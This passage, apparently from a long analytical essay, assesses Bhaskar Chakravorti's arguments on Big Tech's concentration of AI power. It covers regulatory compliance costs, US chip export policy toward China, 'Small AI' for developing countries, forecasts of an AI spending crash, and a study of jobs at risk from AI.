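The labs have also become giants. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a price likely to value it at well over $1 trillion, according to Critical Takes. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic to the five big technology firms only modestly eases the worry that a few firms will decide what AI is for. The two labs do have partly different motives from the other five. Both earn money from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use their models, which gives them reasons to work on programming or research tools that an advertising company might neglect. This difference may not last, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

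Open-weight models spread power more widely, but most users still need to rent chips to run them, often from the same cloud providers, and depend on the developers to keep publishing new versions.

The rivalry also depends on investors who are willing to fund losses. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railroad era could let dominant firms absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first. The partnerships would make this easier, since the FTC staff found that they leave open a full acquisition. A lab that runs short of money would probably turn first to the partner that already owns part of it and supplies its servers. Competition in 2026 is therefore strong evidence against a monopoly today, but it is a weaker guide to what would happen if investors stopped funding losses.

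### What rules cost small firms

The claim that regulation helps the largest firms depends on fixed costs, meaning costs that don't grow with a firm's sales. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing an AI product and documenting the results costs any firm $400,000 a year. A startup with $2 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, and a company with $200 billion would spend 0.0002%. A similar calculation illustrates Chakravorti's patchwork argument. If three countries have different rules and a firm can reuse half of its work in the second and third, the bill rises to $800,000, which is 40% of the startup's revenue and 0.0004% of the large company's.

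For a lab that spends $1 billion to train a model, $800,000 in compliance costs equals 0.08% of the training bill. Such costs could ruin a startup that sells software for screening job applicants, but they do little to explain why there are so few frontier labs.

Real estimates are of a similar size. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group, says the EU's AI Act can require a quality management system costing up to €330,000, plus yearly audits at €23,000 per model. FEE describes these costs as "crushing" for startups. The figures appear to come from the upper end of estimates in a 2021 study for the European Commission. They apply to uses the law classes as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring, so a startup making a recipe chatbot would not face them.

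The best evidence that regulation can favor large firms comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and from Google and Facebook in particular.

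This supports Chakravorti's argument, though the mechanism differs slightly from his. The websites chose which vendors to keep, and a cautious website may trust Google to obey a new law more than a company it barely knows. Small vendors could lose business this way even if compliance cost them nothing. A bank buying AI might reason similarly. But websites then added vendors again, and by the end of 2018 the effect had disappeared overall, remaining only in advertising, the category regulators scrutinized most closely. The study also concerns a law about personal data, so it can show that the risk is real but not how large it is for AI.

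Legislators can avoid much of the problem by exempting small firms. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. The startup in the example would pay nothing under this law, and a new frontier lab with little revenue would have lighter duties than OpenAI. The EU's AI Act gives small companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but those that sell high-risk products still have to comply. Chakravorti's warning therefore applies better to the European law than to the Californian one.

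The largest developers have a mixed record on regulation, though they would be expected to support it if it reliably helped them. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" but was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. Anthropic, however, endorsed SB 53. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that incumbents often write the rules that govern them. Both accounts can be true, because a company may like a licensing system that keeps others out and dislike a rule that makes it liable for harm.

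People with different aims have also used the patchwork argument. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, partly on the grounds that fifty sets of rules are especially hard on startups. A single national rule would solve that problem even if it required almost nothing. Chakravorti wanted to limit the power of large firms, but removing state laws frees those firms from the same rules.

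Some rules would put the burden on the large firms from the start. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, proposes more competition among compute providers, a more level field for developers of models and applications, and open distribution channels. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise want regulation to address the industry's structure, because several of its layers are concentrated. A rule requiring cloud providers to offer equal access to their chips, for example, would be hard to administer, but it would cost startups nothing and could lower their bills. It would also address the access problem that FTC staff identified, without requiring proof that a partnership is a merger. Tech Policy Press' *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*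 argues that safety rules and action against monopolies depend on each other, since powerful companies can evade or distort rules that stand alone. This is more persuasive than the view that regulation as a whole either helps or hurts incumbents.

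## Spending, jobs and the US–China race: the consequences Chakravorti draws

Since 2025, Chakravorti has written less about how the large firms came to control AI and more about what their control leads to. He has covered American policy toward China, spending on data centers, the threat to office jobs and the risk of disaster.

### Trump's AI plan and Chinese competition

In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which called for less regulation, more data centers and more exports of American AI. Chakravorti responded on August 12 in the Foreign Policy article *Trump’s AI Action Plan Is at War With Itself* (2025). He described the plan as an attempt to speed up AI by any means possible in order to beat China. According to the article's summary, a self-contradictory mix of US policies "may already be stimulating Chinese AI".

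The clearest contradiction concerns chips. The plan promotes exports of American technology while tightening controls on AI chips bound for China, as the Korea Economic Institute's *Trump's AI Action Plan Belies Contradictions Between Innovation and Security* (2025) explains. Yet the plan came out a week after the administration approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a powerful chip for running AI models, according to Just Security. Withholding chips slows Chinese labs but sends customers to Chinese chipmakers, while selling chips keeps the labs dependent on Nvidia but gives them compute. Either policy might work if Washington kept to it for years, but switching between them gives Chinese labs some American chips and a strong reason to replace them.

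Washington has repeatedly changed its policy on selling Nvidia's AI chips to China. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it in July, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% share. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in October that the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. This supports Chakravorti's claim as far as chips go, although Beijing is partly responsible.

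The claim is weaker for models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, the open-weight model that alarmed American investors, in January 2025, six months before the plan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. So the plan's contradictions can't have started China's push into open-weight models, though they may have helped sustain it. Chinese open-weight models still trail the strongest American models by some months, which is what one would expect if the chip shortage is still holding them back.

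The other difficulty is with allies. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw a tension between seeking "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, since foreign governments were already worried about depending on US cloud providers. Cameron Kerry of Brookings expected the plan's export program to increase demand for "sovereign AI", which a country controls itself.

In June 2026 the US gave those governments a better reason to worry when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026), the order set off a debate in India about building small models at home. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, treated the government's power to shut down a lab's products as a risk for investors. That power is also a problem for Chakravorti's earlier argument that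 the companies decide what AI is for, because a government overruled one of the strongest of them.

His position on China also contains a tension, because stronger Chinese AI is bad for anyone who wants the US to stay ahead, but free Chinese models are among the few things that weaken the large American firms' dominance. Chakravorti relies on this effect in *The short seller’s argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants...* (2026), which cites an estimate that open-weight models are pushing down the price of running AI by 30% to 50% a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost between about $13 and $34 in three years.

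### Big AI and Small AI

In *How to Make AI More Useful*, published in Foreign Policy on October 27, Chakravorti (2025) contrasted "Big AI" with "Small AI". He called Big AI, the expensive pursuit of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), "a pursuit of power without purpose". Small AI has "good enough" power for a particular need in farming, health care, education, climate forecasting or finance. He wanted investment to shift toward the 6.7 billion people of the developing world, where he saw a market of at least $200 billion.

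In 2021 Chakravorti complained that huge bets crowded out smaller projects, but he named hardly any. He now gives specific examples. In his June 2026 commentary, he estimates that using AI to detect crop disease in seven African countries could be worth $6.1 billion to 14 million small farmers, or about $436 each. In countries such as India and Kenya, he wants lenders to use AI on payment records to judge borrowers who have no formal credit history. In rich countries, he wants AI used to modernize the old software of banks and ministries.

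The $200 billion market estimate is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes to about $30 a person across 6.7 billion people. That many people must also include China, which has big AI companies of its own. The $6.1 billion is a benefit to farmers, and a company selling them an app would collect only part of it. That may be a good argument for public funding but is a weaker one for investors.

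It is also doubtful that the large developers are ignoring these markets. According to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), less than 1% of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, and 2.2 billion people are still offline. But most people in the developing world live in middle-income countries, and ORF Middle East reports that India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and their neighbors now have the largest and fastest-growing user groups for frontier systems. Chakravorti's own commentary also weakens his claim that frontier labs aren't pitching unglamorous work such as dealing with old banking software, because it mentions that IBM's shares fell 13.2% when Anthropic argued that Claude could do that work.

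Whether Small AI would free anyone from the large firms depends on how it is built. The Nuru app in Kenya is nearly independent of them. It lets a farmer photograph a diseased leaf and get a diagnosis without continuous internet access, according to United Nations University. Its developers used TensorFlow, Google's free software, but Google can't switch off an app that already runs on the phone.

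A math tutor in Ghana that the World Bank supported is more exposed, because it reaches students through WhatsApp, which Meta owns. In January 2026 Meta barred general-purpose AI chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses, and competition authorities, including Italy's, challenged the ban. The tutor is not a general-purpose chatbot, but Meta could extend the ban to it. Credit scoring in India has a similar weakness. UPI, the payment network that Chakravorti praises, is public, but two apps, Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay, handle roughly four-fifths of the payments, so the companies that run them see much of the data a lender would want.

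Small AI therefore reduces dependence most when it uses an open-weight model that runs on a cheap device and that someone local can maintain. A local service built on an American model could stop working overnight, as the June order shows. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team, told the AI Now Institute that large firms have "absolutely no incentive" to research less resource-intensive AI, and that small local projects will have to join together to compete. Her first claim is overstated, since Google and Microsoft both publish small models and everyone who runs a model wants it to cost less. Her second claim seems right, because a crop app for one country can rarely pay for its own research.

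### The forecast of a crash

In the October article, Chakravorti wrote that Big AI "seems poised for a crash" and put spending on it at close to $3 trillion by 2029. Morgan Stanley had projected nearly the same amount, according to *The $3 trillion AI bet* (2025). That figure now looks low. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on the company totals in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion. Even if the four kept their annual spending at the 2026 level, their total for 2025 through 2029 would pass $3.3 trillion.

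More than a year after the article, the crash has not happened. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua. The revenue shows that other companies are still buying chips, but it is little evidence of whether the chips will earn back what they cost.

The buyers' finances look weaker. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they now invest more cash than their businesses bring in. Companies this profitable can borrow or sell shares to cover the gap. Few others could match Google's plan to raise $80 billion, which it announced in mid-2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

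Chakravorti's June commentary gives more detail on the financial case. The consulting firm Bain estimates that AI needs $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on compute, and expects revenue to fall $800 billion short. Oracle has $248 billion in data-center leases that run for 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often run for five, so it would still owe rent if those customers left. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). That is disappointing for the sellers, although many companies would still find a saving of 8% worthwhile if the AI itself cost little.

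Some forecasts of a crash depend on the technology failing. Storm (2025) argued in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that adding more data, chips and money cannot produce general intelligence, and that the data-center bubble will therefore pop. Results from the past year weaken that argument. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including, in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. The financial argument for a crash still stands, because proving a theorem brings in no revenue, and many railroad investors were ruined even though the railroads worked.

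The same results bear on Chakravorti's complaint about "power without purpose". In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected that companies use famous problems as a benchmark, when the real aim of mathematics is understanding. Their objection is close to Chakravorti's.

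Weather forecasting is evidence against Chakravorti's argument. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. One of the five firms he discusses built this specialized system, and it meets a need on his list. As with AlphaFold, it shows that a large company can pursue a good purpose, though the company chose that purpose itself.

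Chakravorti sees some benefit in a crash. In a comment that The Wire quotes, he argued that a bubble keeps competitors on a "treadmill of continuous acceleration", while a bust favors efficiency, useful products and more safeguards. The dot-com crash offers some support for this, since it left behind cheap fiber-optic cable that later internet companies used for years. But AI chips lose their value much faster than cable, so a newcomer who bought them after a crash would have less time to benefit. It seems at least as likely that dominant firms would absorb their weakened rivals, as Wheeler warned they could.

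In his investment advice, Chakravorti argues that lasting profits go to companies selling what everyone else has to pay for, such as Cisco's routers in the dot-com years and later Amazon's cloud. Cisco is an awkward example for an investor, because its shares lost more than 80% of their value after peaking in 2000 and did not pass that peak until December 2025. Amazon's cloud is a better example, but if it succeeds again, a crash would leave power with a firm that was on his 2021 list.

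### The jobs study

In March 2026 Chakravorti's team published Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, an index of American jobs at risk from AI that covers 784 occupations. The "Wired Belts" are technology hubs and university towns, which the researchers compare with the industrial regions that lost their factories. They estimate that 9.3 million of 151 million jobs, about 6%, are at risk over the next two to five years, along with $757 billion in annual pay. The estimate ranges from 2.7 million jobs with slower AI adoption to 19.5 million with faster adoption. Among large metropolitan areas, Silicon Valley has the highest share of jobs at risk, at 9.9%, according to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*.

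The estimate starts from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, which the researchers used to score how far AI already automates each kind of task. They assumed that automation follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and they moved every task the same distance along it. If p is the automated share of a task, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the move multiplies the odds of every task by the same factor k:

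new odds = k × old odds

If k were 3 (an invented value), a task that is 10% automated would rise to 25%, one at 50% to 75%, and one at 90% to about 96%.

The researchers predicted job losses from AI's effects on tasks using a relationship that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson had estimated from recent decades of employment data. If AI takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it. Employers also need fewer people if AI leaves less work overall. The researchers then reduced the predicted losses for physical work and multiplied the results by each occupation's employment and median pay.

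The wide range comes from moving the tasks a shorter or longer distance along the curve, not from statistical error. The index leaves out any new jobs that AI creates, because the researchers found the evidence on them too thin. They describe the results as scenarios and "not a forecast". They also tell readers not to believe that AI will simply move people to higher-value work, but a study that leaves out new jobs can't rule that out. They find that the jobs AI helps most are often the ones most at risk. Both measures draw on Claude usage data, so part of that overlap may only reflect which occupations use Claude heavily.

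Anthropic, however, reported "limited evidence that AI has affected employment to date", along with signs of slower hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, according to TechTarget's *Is AI replacing jobs?*. MIT's often-quoted figure of 11.7% of the workforce is higher than Digital Planet's 6%, but it measures the work AI could do at a reasonable cost, not predicted job losses (Fortune, 2025).

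The study's method is itself evidence of concentration, because a university team had to use data that two AI companies chose to release in order to estimate how AI will affect American workers. The researchers want the government to require public companies and agencies to report layoffs and hiring that result from AI. Others could then check such estimates without relying on AI companies to volunteer data.

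In May 2026, Chakravorti argued in *The prophet of the ‘Wired Belt’ says capitalism is finally eating itself* that companies funding AI are shrinking the workforce and customer base they depend on. This is in tension with his forecast of a crash, because if AI replaces $757 billion of labor a year, somebody should be willing to pay a lot for it. Both forecasts could come true if cheap open-weight models let employers save on wages while paying the labs little. But if most companies find as little value in AI as the Bain survey suggests, job losses should be near the bottom of the range.

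### The "doomsday" essay and the nuclear comparison

Chakravorti's most alarming article, *As an AI Scholar, I Am Now Putting a High Probability on...*, warned of an "AI doomsday" in Foreign Policy on March 25, 2026. According to Digital Planet's summary, it drew on historic crises that grew out of uncontrolled spending and a lack of purposeful direction. Corporate concentration may also be part of the argument, since Dear Hueman's *A Leading AI Scholar Says Doomsday Is Now Probable* (2026), a summary written by an AI, lists it as one of seven threats. But the example in that summary is a payments company that dismissed 40% of its staff, which concerns jobs rather than concentration, so it is weak evidence of what Chakravorti argued.

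Also in Foreign Policy that week, Chakravorti (2026) compared AI with nuclear weapons. He thought them a better parallel than electricity or the Industrial Revolution because their early years also combined brinkmanship, market speculation and weak institutions, and because the risks called for coordination. The comparison fits the US–China rivalry fairly well but fits badly with his views on concentration. Governments have tried since the 1960s to keep nuclear weapons in as few hands as possible, whereas the Bell decree spread the transistor as widely as possible. If AI is like nuclear weapons, opening up the large firms' models could be dangerous, and a small number of developers is easier to monitor.

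Small AI offers a way to reconcile the two by spreading modest, useful systems while governments control the most powerful ones. The US tried something similar in the 1950s, when it shared nuclear reactors for peaceful use under the Atoms for Peace program. But India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A crop-disease app is much harder to misuse than a reactor, but a capable open-weight model that can tutor students can also help write malicious software.

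Chakravorti's latest proposal, in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, is more modest. He called for a "Public Risk Statement" that would account for AI's hidden costs to the public. Securities law already requires a company to disclose what could hurt its shareholders, but it covers harm to anyone else only if that harm might eventually cost the shareholders money. A public statement would leave the patents, data and compute in the companies' hands. Unlike the settlements he wanted in 2021, though, it could cover a lab that no government has accused of monopoly.
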